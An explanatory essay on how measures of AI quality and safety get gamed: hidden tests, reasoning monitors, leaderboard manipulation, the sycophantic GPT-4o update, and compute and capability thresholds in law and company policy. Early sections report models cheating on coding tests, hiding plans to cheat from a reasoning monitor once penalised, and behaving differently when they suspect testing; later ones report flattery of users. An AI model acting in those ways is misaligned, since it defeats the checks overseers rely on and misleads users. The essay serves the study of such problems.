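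Different kinds of measure are more likely to have different errors, so a developer could combine them. For example, a coding agent could be rewarded only if its program passes the tests and a reviewer finds the code easy to read. This also helps when the tests omit a goal such as readability, since the agent can no longer gain by sacrificing it. However, somebody first has to notice that the tests don't measure readability.

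### Keeping some checks hidden

A model has more trouble exploiting a test it can't see. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changed the tests for coding problems to contradict the instructions. A model could pass only by ignoring the instructions, so every pass was a sign of cheating. Hiding the tests reduced cheating to nearly zero, but it also made models worse at the original, solvable problems, because they could no longer use the tests to find honest mistakes. Letting models read the tests but not edit them was a compromise.

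Hidden checks can also catch bad behaviour after the fact, but they become less useful if developers train on the results. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had one model read another's written reasoning to look for plans to cheat. The monitor worked well at first because the models often stated their plans. When the researchers penalised models for what the monitor found, some continued to cheat but stopped writing about it. The check had become part of the reward, so training favoured reasoning that looked innocent.

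A model may also guess that a check exists. OpenAI says that by the end of capabilities training, some models reasoned about tests so elaborately that researchers had trouble telling whether a model thought it was being tested. In one transcript reproduced by Højmark and colleagues, a model recognised a conflict between the grader and the developers as a trap and sided with the developers for that reason. A developer who counted this as good behaviour would misunderstand why the model did it.

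### Building better graders

A grader with fewer errors leaves fewer flaws for training to exploit. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, larger preference models allowed more optimisation before quality declined. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a more targeted approach, in which developers predicted which unwanted habits reinforcement learning would encourage, such as answers that follow a template or contain unnecessary formatting, then filtered out examples or changed the reward to suppress them. Across 318 training runs, they accurately predicted how changes to the reward would suppress unwanted behaviour.

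This works best for habits that a developer can recognise. Excessive formatting is easy to count, but a false claim in a long legal argument may take an expert hours to find. Forlini reports that OpenAI describes fighting reward hacking as a constant effort and says it has patched the vast majority of the hacks it has observed. That doesn't include the hacks nobody has observed, which probably look most like good work.

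Improving the grader also helps less against reward-seeking than against other kinds of reward hacking. If the grader rewards exactly what the developers want, a reward-seeking model earns full marks, so training does not correct its reward-seeking. The model can then misbehave later, when the grader is absent or the model believes the grader rewards something else. The late version of o3 kept its promise 91% of the time when its documents described a grader that rewarded honesty, so a developer who tested it only under those conditions might have thought it trustworthy.

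## How do scores and user metrics shape competition between AI products?

Few potential users of a new AI model have time to test it against its rivals, so many look at a ranking instead. Companies therefore compete for high rankings as well as for customers, and they base some training decisions on what raises a model's rank. They also use data from their own users, such as ratings and return visits, to decide which version of a product to release.

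### What a top score is worth

According to VentureBeat, developers and business customers closely watch the rankings from Artificial Analysis, an independent benchmarking company. AI companies also quote test scores in their marketing. Willison (2025) wrote in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that people were judging billions of dollars of investment by the scores on another ranking, Chatbot Arena. A high position probably also helps companies recruit, since researchers who want to work on the best models have to guess which company will build them.

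First place on Chatbot Arena can change hands within days. An experimental version of Google's Gemini reached the top on 14 November 2024, a new version of OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o replaced it on 20 November, and another version of Gemini regained first place the next day. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argues that a company could hardly top the ranking twice in one week unless it was testing several versions at once.

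Rankings also influence which model a company releases. Near the end of development, a company usually has several candidates, each better at different things. Suppose one writes slightly better code and another scores 30 points higher on a public leaderboard. The company may well choose the second, because a leaderboard lead is much easier to advertise. Its next model will then probably build on whatever made that candidate popular.

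### Votes between anonymous answers

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started Chatbot Arena in 2023. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. The site uses the Bradley–Terry formula to turn the votes into scores. A model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of the time, and one that leads by 10 points should win about 51%.

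Visitors ask new questions every day, so a model can't memorise the answers. They also ask for things that a multiple-choice test can't cover, such as a wedding speech. But they usually can't tell whether a confident answer about tax law is correct, and they vote long before anyone acts on it. Willison describes the voters as a community of model enthusiasts, whose requests and tastes may differ from those of staff at a hospital or a law firm.

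### Testing many versions and publishing one

Singh and colleagues examined about 2 million votes, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They found that some companies tested many versions privately under false names and published the score of only one. Between January and March 2025, they counted 27 private versions from Meta, 10 from Google and none from academic laboratories. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images.

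To test whether this matters, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a small model from Cohere, the AI company where many of them worked. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four models between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. A company that published only the higher score would have gained several places each time.

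Arena, the organisation that runs the site (then called LMArena), replied that the identical copies' scores were within each other's margins of error, so the difference between them was ordinary noise. That is true, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because the best of several noisy scores is still likely to be inflated by luck.

### How much of the gain is luck?

Suppose a company tests N variants that are all equally good, with a true score of 1,200. Each measured score has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10 points, roughly what the margins for the identical copies imply. The expected value of the best score is

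1,200 + 10 × m

where m is the average of the largest of N random draws from a standard bell curve.

| Variants tested | m | Expected best score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1,200 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1,206 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1,215 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 1,220 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 1,222 |

The overstatement grows as the company adds variants, but more and more slowly. Collecting more votes on each variant reduces it. Arena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which fits this calculation fairly well. Between evenly matched models, 3,000 votes leave an error of about 6 points, and multiplying that by 2.25 gives about 14. That figure is lower if many of the votes are ties.

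Singh and colleagues reported much larger gains from a simulation, but their paper gives conflicting figures, with about 100 points for 10 variants in a summary and about 50 points for 20 in the main text. Arena objected that they had chosen the spread between variants arbitrarily, and this seems right. By the same formula, a gain of 100 points from 10 variants requires a standard deviation of about 65 points, far more than the noise in the real scores.

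However, variants can also differ in quality. Suppose their true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points and the error is still 10. The highest-scoring of 27 variants will score about 45 points above average. About 36 of those points are real and 9 are luck, by the formula for regressional Goodhart. Arena similarly argues that its site helps companies find their best models, as a good benchmark should.

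But the 36 points measure only how much better the variant is at winning votes on Chatbot Arena. It may be more accurate than the others or just more charming. The advantage is also unfair if rivals don't know that they can test many variants. In another simulation, Singh and colleagues showed that a weaker family of models could outrank a stronger one this way.

Luck adds less to a model's score after release because the model keeps collecting votes, and nobody has selected the new ones for being favourable. If luck added 11 points to a score based on 3,000 votes, 2,000 more votes would reduce that to about 7 points, and 30,000 more would reduce it to 1. Arena promised that if a model's maker had tested more than 10 models in parallel, it would mark the model's score as "provisional" until the model had 2,000 fresh votes. This is a sensible change, though journalists are likely to write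 about a new model while its score is still provisional.

### Who gets to practise?

Arena denied favouring large companies. It said it had published its testing rules in March 2024, that anyone could submit as many variants as Arena had room for, and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models. Singh and colleagues say Cohere had never tested models privately before their experiment, and that they learned of the practice only after asking Arena why their model was appearing so rarely. Arena also promised to state explicitly that all providers may test several variants, which suggests its rules could have been clearer.

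Companies whose models take part also receive visitors' requests, which they can use for training. The researchers estimate that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights had received 29.7% combined. A company with more model variants on the site collects more requests. When the researchers increased their variants from one to three, their share of requests rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

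Singh and colleagues tested how much such data helps by training versions of a model on the same amount of material but varying the share that came from Chatbot Arena. Raising that share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on the ArenaHard test from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 requests and uses a judge model to pick the winners, so the result is not evidence about human votes.

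The researchers answer that ArenaHard scores have a 98.6% correlation with Chatbot Arena scores. But that correlation comes from models that nobody trained for the test, and it may not hold for models that are. Their experiment is good evidence that companies can train for this style of request, but it doesn't show how many places they would gain in a ranking based on human votes.

### The Llama 4 dispute

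Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025 and advertised a high Chatbot Arena score for one of them, Maverick. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that Meta privately tested 27 variants on the leaderboard before making one public, which ranked second. Meta had tuned that experimental version for conversation, and people who downloaded Maverick got a different model.

Meta's announcement said that the score belonged to an experimental chat version, but many readers missed this. That version gave long, cheerful answers with a lot of emoji. LMArena changed its rules and said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to voters. Meta replied that it experiments with many customised versions. When LMArena tested the downloadable version, it ranked around 32nd.

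Luck can't account for a gap that large. The experimental version was probably much better at winning votes, so more votes would have confirmed its score without helping anyone who wanted to use Maverick. The remedy is to require that the ranked model be the one people can get. Singh and colleagues note that the site had not guaranteed this.

### An index made of nine tests

Artificial Analysis ranks models by their average performance on a set of tests. Its Intelligence Index gives equal weight to four categories. Artificial Analysis divides them as follows:

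| Category | Tests and their weights |
|---|---|
| Knowledge work | Long business projects (15%), tasks across office software (5%), questions about long documents (5%) |
| Coding | Changes to real software projects (15%), tasks on a command line (10%) |
| Science | Research tasks on a command line (15%), hard physics problems (10%) |
| General | Factual accuracy (10%), avoiding wrong guesses (5%), difficult expert-written questions (10%) |

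A model that improves by 10 percentage points on the software projects gains 1.5 points on the index, while the same improvement on long documents adds 0.5. If both improvements cost the same, a company that wants to rank higher should work on software, even if its customers mostly need help with documents.

A small change to the scoring weights can also change whether a company has reason to train its model to guess. Suppose a model can correctly answer half the factual questions and would get a tenth of the others right by guessing. If the full 15% depended on accuracy, the model would score 7.5 points by declining to answer the others and 8.25 by guessing. With the actual weights, it scores 10 points if it declines (5 for accuracy and 5 for giving no wrong answers) and about 5.5 if it always guesses.

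In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gave Anthropic's model a score of 65, the highest of any model. The other leading scores come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026):

| Model | Index score |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 62 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 60 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 57 |

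A model's average score can rise even as it gets worse at something a customer needs. GPT-6.2 Sol scored 2 points higher than its predecessor on the index but 3 points lower on the company's separate index for coding agents. It scored lower there mainly because it more often left key facts out of its answers to one set of questions.

Other rankings disagree about which company's model is first, so OpenAI and Anthropic can each truthfully advertise a first place. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, rank GPT-6.2 Astra first on their own benchmark, though they consider it bad at software engineering. They chose fields where they expect the best models to matter most, such as chip design and quantitative trading, and left out others, such as government and real estate.

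### When the tests change

In September 2026, one model moved up the Intelligence Index because Artificial Analysis had changed the tests. At the start of the month, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Claude Fable 5.1 at 66 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 61. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra that week. It performed about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the first assessment, which OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* reproduces.

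Artificial Analysis then updated the index twice in quick succession. By 9 September, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 were tied at 53, with Astra 6 points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol (Artificial Analysis, *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1*, 2026). All the models scored lower because the new tests were harder, but the new tests also suited Astra better. Two journalists writing about Astra, one on its first day and the other a week later, could have reached different conclusions from the same source.

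Artificial Analysis had good reasons for changing its index. In the first update, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped a science test because leading models had saturated it. It also doubled the weight of tests with private questions or answers, from 20% to 40%, to make the index harder to game. It raised that share to 45% in the second update. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) raised it to 60% and replaced several more tests. After the October changes, six models each led at least one of the nine tests.

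Keeping benchmark questions private stops a company from training on the answers, but it can't ensure that the questions are worth answering. In *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, the AI researcher Lambert (2026) writes, "Hill-climbing is easy, knowing what to hill-climb is hard." He says that hill-climbing, or raising scores, is expensive, but that developers understand it much better than they understand how to create meaningful benchmarks for the most capable models.

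### When approval became a reward

A company that wants a useful product can collect signals from its users, but these may not solve Lambert's problem. OpenAI used such signals in an update to GPT-4o, which it finished rolling out on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

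OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what changed in an update that made ChatGPT more sycophantic, or more likely to tell people what they want to hear. OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and helpfulness. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down is often useful because it usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

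The update also included changes to how the model used memory and recent data, and each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. Suppose, for illustration, that the main reward gives a candid answer 0.20 more than a flattering one, and each of three changes gives the flattering answer an extra 0.08. With any two of the changes, the candid answer still leads by 0.04. With all three, the flattering answer leads by 0.04, so training starts to favour it.

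OpenAI's tests of the update before release mostly looked good. It did well on the standard evaluations, and people seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares their behaviour with everyone else's. None of the tests that OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy, although its researchers were already studying related problems.

Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI's test results were good. OpenAI released the update and later called this the wrong decision. The testers had noticed something that the tests did not measure. But testers are sometimes wrong too, and a company that delayed a release whenever someone felt uneasy would release very little.

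OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let some volunteers try new versions early. It also promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a release, even if the A/B tests looked good and the evidence was only qualitative. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and that one default personality could not suit them all.

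### Counting return visits

A thumbs-up records how someone felt about a single answer. Companies also look at what people do over time, and OpenAI's A/B tests already included patterns of use. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people did what they came to do. It said it also paid attention to whether they came back daily, weekly or monthly, because this showed that ChatGPT was useful.

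In November 2025, the New York Times reported that people who tested the flattering version of GPT-4o were more likely to come back each day. It also reported that the head of ChatGPT had told staff in October that the company faced intense competition, and had set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

A single charming answer is less likely to bring a user back than to earn a thumbs-up, but return visits don't show why someone came back. A programmer may return every day because the model saves her an hour of work, while a lonely man may do so because its answers reinforce his belief that his family is against him. Someone who gets a complete answer to a tax question may have no reason to return until next year.

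A company could learn more by asking a sample of users, a month after they got advice, whether they followed it and were glad they did. It could then compare the answers for two versions of the model. This would be slow, and some people would still misjudge the advice. But the company would at least record a bad business plan as a failure once the business had closed, even if the user had originally given the plan a thumbs-up.

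### Do customers correct misleading scores?

Customers eventually find out whether a product works, which is one reason not to worry too much. A company that buys a model because of its ranking can stop paying if the model fails. Customers can also try several models on their own work, as Hong did for Epoch AI. The GPT-4o episode gives this argument some support, because a few days of real use revealed a problem that OpenAI's tests had missed.

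Price also limits the value of a top ranking. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, recommends the top-ranked model for long or difficult tasks but thinks it is not appreciably better than Claude Opus 5.5 for most purposes. Kan and colleagues likewise say that many tasks don't justify its price.

Artificial Analysis publishes the cost of running each model on its index, which makes it easier to decide whether a higher score is worth the price. In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 at $10.04 per task, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55 at $1.27. If the scores were success rates, using Opus for 100 tasks would produce three more successes and cost $877 more, or about $292 per extra success. A law firm might pay that to avoid a serious mistake, but a shop sorting its emails would not.

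Even prices can mislead customers, because AI companies usually charge by the token, a short piece of text, and a model with a lower price per token can cost more per task. Anthropic charges less per token for Fable 5.2 than it did for Fable 5.1, but the cost per task on the index was $13.04 for Fable 5.1 in October and $26.54 for Fable 5.2 in November.

Customers can best tell when a score is misleading if they can see a product's failures and have a reason to count them. A business that uses AI to process invoices will notice if half the totals are wrong. But the experienced programmers in METR's first trial believed that AI had made them faster when it had made them slower, so even skilled customers can misjudge a tool they use every day. By the time customers discover that a model is disappointing, its maker may already have used the score to raise money or attract staff.

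Competition is worst at correcting flattery, because flattery distorts the judgement customers use to choose between products. Some users disliked the new GPT-4o, and their complaints helped. If the update's flattery had been a little less obvious, fewer people would have noticed it, and those who enjoyed the agreement would have kept coming back. OpenAI would then have counted them as satisfied customers.

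## How do companies and governments turn aims such as safety into thresholds?

If a company promises to pause once its models become dangerous, people can argue indefinitely about whether the models are dangerous yet, and the company stands to lose money by agreeing that they are. Rules and commitments therefore usually include a threshold, a level at which a developer has to do something extra. With a threshold, the developer knows in advance what it must do, and outsiders can check whether it kept its word. But the developer also has a reason to stay just below the threshold, or to measure in a way that keeps it there.

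### From a feared outcome to a duty

Suppose people fear that an AI model will help someone with little training release a dangerous virus. They need something they can observe before that happens. A technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by AI developers, explains how companies approach this in their safety frameworks. A developer first names a capability that would be too dangerous without safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical backgrounds make and use biological weapons. It then designs a test, which might ask novices to simulate the main steps, some with the model and some without. If the model helps them enough, it has reached a capability threshold and the developer must add safeguards.

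Someone has to decide how much help from a model is enough to require action. If 5% of novices succeed without the model and 10% succeed with it, the model has doubled their success rate, but 90% of them still fail. A developer would have to act if its cut-off were a doubling of the success rate, but not if it were a 50% success rate. No experiment can show which cut-off is right, because that depends on how much risk people are willing to accept.

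Such tests are also slow. The trial with 153 novices took months and was still too small to rule out a doubling. A developer that releases several models a year will probably rely on quicker tests, such as written questions, which are further from the feared outcome.

### Counting operations

Lawmakers have mostly based their thresholds on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which is an even less direct measure of harm. The EU's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

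California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10^26 training operations, including those used in later stages such as reinforcement learning. Developers must publish information about each new model above this threshold and report critical safety incidents. Those with yearly revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and follow it. New York's RAISE Act uses the same compute threshold.

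Developers can estimate compute before they start training. If a language model uses all its parameters on every piece of text, then

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × pieces of training text

Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 15 trillion pieces of text takes about 1.8 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU's threshold and below California's. People can calculate this without agreeing on whether the model is intelligent or dangerous.

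Compute is also hard to hide. If an advanced chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 25,000 chips would need nearly four months to do 10^26 operations. Anthropic calls compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

But a fixed amount of compute doesn't correspond to a fixed level of ability. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 operations (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). Some of these models had advanced the frontier of what AI could do. Anthropic clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, according to a LessWrong post (backslashN, *backslashN's Shortform*, 2026), so these models appear to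 fall outside California's definition of a frontier model. The EU's threshold is a tenth of California's, so it probably still covers them.

A reply to backslashN points out that "most" allows for exceptions, so Anthropic's strongest models, such as Mythos and Fable, may have used more. If even one did, Anthropic would still count as a frontier developer in California, but the duty to publish information about each new frontier model would not apply to its models below the threshold.

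The gap will grow if training methods keep improving. Suppose the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. A model that needs 10^26 operations today would need about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years and 3.7 × 10^24 in three, which is below even the EU's threshold. backslashN worries about the effect on proposed international agreements, many of which rely on monitoring large clusters of chips. If smaller clusters can train dangerous models, inspectors who monitor only the large ones will miss them.

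In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argue that compute should serve as a first filter to determine which models get a closer look, and that other evidence should determine which safeguards those models need. A filter can be crude if its mistakes are easy to correct. When a harmless model crosses the threshold, its developer has to do some extra testing and paperwork.

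Missing a dangerous model is worse, and both laws include some protection against it. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold for other reasons, such as how many businesses use it, and can change the threshold itself. In California, a state department must review the definitions every year from 2027. Kaplan's disclosure is therefore a better argument for updating the 10^26 threshold than for no longer using compute as the measure. A lower threshold would affect more small developers, but lawmakers could exempt those with low revenue.

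### Limiting the loss

Pachocki of OpenAI has proposed a limit based on log-perplexity, or pretraining loss. Developers would agree not to train models to a loss below a set threshold until they were better at understanding and monitoring AI. Unlike a compute limit, this accounts for better pretraining methods, because a model that learns more from the same compute will have a lower loss.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss does not capture gains from reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A limit on loss would have treated them alike. Lorica reports Anthropic's concern that such a limit would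 encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own.

Developers could also cheat, because a model's loss is infinite if it gives the correct next piece of text a probability of zero. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a model that never uses the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its loss on ordinary text would be infinite, so it would comply with any limit. Auditors would notice this trick, but they might miss subtler ones. It may also be unclear what counts as cheating, for example if a company starts training its models to predict several pieces of text at once instead of just the next one.

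Larsen and colleagues also worry that companies could build up better training methods that they aren't yet allowed to use. Those methods could leak, or a company could use them all at once when the limit ended. Larsen and colleagues still think the proposal would help, provided a reasonable third party oversaw it, because developers could close loopholes and add further limits once they had agreed on the first.

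### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Another threshold is meant as a warning that AI is improving faster than people can oversee it. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that, under Anthropic's safety policy, this threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if the increase is plausibly due to AI.

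Infobae reported in October 2026 that Claude had written over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September, and that the company's engineers were each contributing over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates how much research Claude leads. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes informal polls in which Anthropic's staff said how much faster AI made them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates the company's overall progress.

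| Signal at Anthropic | Figure |
|---|---|
| Code contributions that Claude wrote | over 90% |
| Daily code per engineer, compared with 2024 | over 45 times |
| Staff's estimate of their own speed-up | about 12 times |
| Research and development work that Claude led | 26% |
| Pace of progress, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | about 2 times |

The amount of code is a poor measure of the pace of research. Suppose an engineer spends half her time coding and half deciding what to build, and each new piece of code needs as much deciding as before. Even if coding took no time, she could only double her output. This argument comes up in a discussion of an analysis of Anthropic's code by Thomas Kwa of METR. If output rises 45-fold, AI is probably doing some of the deciding too, or people are writing a lot of code they would not have bothered with before. One participant says that people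 can test more product ideas when code is easier to produce, but that they find good ones about as often as before.

The share of research that Claude leads is a closer proxy for the feared outcome. It rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, but this estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. A model can also lead a quarter of the research without speeding it up overall.

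By contrast, Decrypt reported in October 2026 that Google DeepMind had found no significant speed-up in its AI progress, though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company attributed one Gemini model's unusually high score to more compute and organisational investment. The following month, according to The News International, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the lab, said that AI helping to build its successors was a major factor in recent gains. Both statements could be true if new ideas are getting harder to find, because AI's help may have kept progress from slowing.

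### How sure is "twice as fast"?

METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data, including the scores of unreleased models. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The threshold is twice the earlier rate, which lies well inside that interval, so this measure alone can't show whether Anthropic has crossed it.

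The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. This is a practical case of Lewis's objection that AI capability has no fixed unit. Whether progress has doubled depends partly on the scale researchers choose.

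The estimate also depends on which models are counted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding recent internal models raised it from about 1.7 to about 1.9. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic may also have had a slow period before October 2025, which would make later progress look faster by comparison.

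The policy also requires the speed-up to be plausibly due to AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If that is right, AI's contribution would raise the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but very uncertain about the 80% figure.

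### Why staff can be ten times faster when progress only doubles

Anthropic's staff said AI made them about 12 times faster, yet METR estimated that the pace of progress had only doubled. Cotra explains how both could be right. Models improve because researchers find better methods and companies use more training compute. If s is the share of normal progress that comes from better methods, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, then doubling the overall pace requires methods to improve (1 + s) / s times as fast. *My picture of the present in AI* puts s at perhaps 60% or 80%, so methods would have to improve 2.7 or 2.25 times as fast. Cotra's estimate is 2.5 to 3 times.

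Finding better methods takes both labour and compute for experiments. In a simple model where they matter equally,

rate of improvement in methods ∝ √(labour × experimental compute)

If experimental compute stays the same, making methods improve 2.5 times as fast takes about six times as much labour (2.5²). The labour needed grows as researchers use up the easier ideas. Cotra's rough guess is that AI must now speed up researchers about tenfold to keep progress at double its old rate.

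That is close to what the staff reported, but they voted with emoji on Slack, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. METR's earlier trial with programmers showed that such self-estimates can be badly wrong.

The same reasoning explains why a smaller engineering speed-up has only a small effect on overall progress. *My picture of the present in AI*, which came out before METR's assessment, estimated that AI made engineering 1.6 times as fast but overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. A threshold of 2 would therefore be much easier to reach if it applied to engineers' productivity than if it applied to progress in the models they build.

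### Declaring that a threshold has been met

Anthropic's early evidence on automated research came partly from a staff survey in its February 2026 risk report. In May, METR criticised the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk from the models was very low, but said Anthropic's evidence was not enough to establish this.

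In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

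On 10 November, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold. Its securities filing, quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), attributed the decision to "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", rather than to what the company had observed from current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner thinks both documents can be right, since the system card is about a single model and the filing is about where the company's research is going.

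Companies have good reason to let expectations count, because if AI research is about to accelerate, a company that waits for clear measurements may have to introduce its safeguards when it has the least time to prepare them. But outsiders have a much harder time checking a forecast than a measurement, and a company that preferred not to act could forecast slower progress. Anthropic's declaration did not clearly go against its own interest either, since the company was about to sell shares to the public and investors may welcome faster progress.

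Outsiders could not fully check the measurements either. METR reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and Anthropic said it did this to avoid speeding up other developers. That concern may be legitimate, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement about a threshold that was supposed to be checkable.

### Contracts that depend on general intelligence

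Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an even harder term to use in a contract. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Nobody can measure this without first deciding which work counts, what "most" means and how well the systems must do it. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and had rights to its technology, but not to AGI. OpenAI therefore had a financial reason to say it had built AGI, and Microsoft had one to deny it.

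In December 2024 The Information reported that Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed on a financial definition of AGI. OpenAI would have achieved it when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Disputes about profit are easier to settle than disputes about intelligence because accounting has more established methods for resolving them. But profit is a poor measure of intelligence. A company might earn $100 billion from a popular but limited chatbot, while a system that could do any job might earn much less if competitors offered something similar for free.

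In October 2025 the companies changed the arrangement so that a panel of independent experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032 even if the panel confirmed AGI, but some other terms, including OpenAI's revenue payments, still depended on the panel's decision. In April 2026 the companies agreed that those payments would continue until 2030 whatever progress OpenAI's technology made, up to a total cap. This replaced a question about intelligence with a date, which is easy to check and was probably enough for deciding when the payments should end.

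Researchers can't avoid the question this way, because they want to know what the systems can do. Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* (2023) sorts systems by how well they perform and how broad their abilities are. A "competent" system performs at least as well as the median skilled adult, and an "expert" one reaches at least the 90th percentile. This avoids a single cut-off, but somebody still has to choose the tasks.

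*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) scores models on ten areas of ability taken from psychological research, including reasoning, memory and speed, each weighted at 10%. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. An average can hide a serious weakness. A model with perfect scores in nine areas and no long-term memory would get 90%, but it would be a poor employee if it forgot each day's work by the next morning. The separate scores therefore matter more than the total, and someone drafting a contract would do better to name the abilities it depends on than to set a total score.

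### Safety scores that rise with capability

A law could require models to reach a minimum score on a safety benchmark. But if more capable models automatically score higher, developers could comply just by making their models more capable. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues tested how often this might happen. They combined many language models' scores on general benchmarks into a single capability score for each model, weighting the benchmarks to capture as much of the variation between models as possible. They then measured how strongly scores on each safety benchmark correlated with this capability score.

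Many of the correlations were high. One example was TruthfulQA, which consists of questions that tempt people to repeat common myths. A model that knows more will avoid more of the myths, even if its developer has done nothing to make it honest. The paper's term for presenting such gains in capability as progress in safety is "safetywashing". Some benchmarks did not follow this pattern. For example, more capable models looked more dangerous on a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, because they knew more.

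A safety benchmark can still be useful when its scores correlate highly with general capability, since a model that knows more medicine may give safer medical advice. But the correlation makes a rising score weak evidence that safety research is working. Comparing models of similar capability gives better evidence. If two models have the same capability score but one gets 85% on a safety test and the other 70%, general ability can't easily explain the difference.

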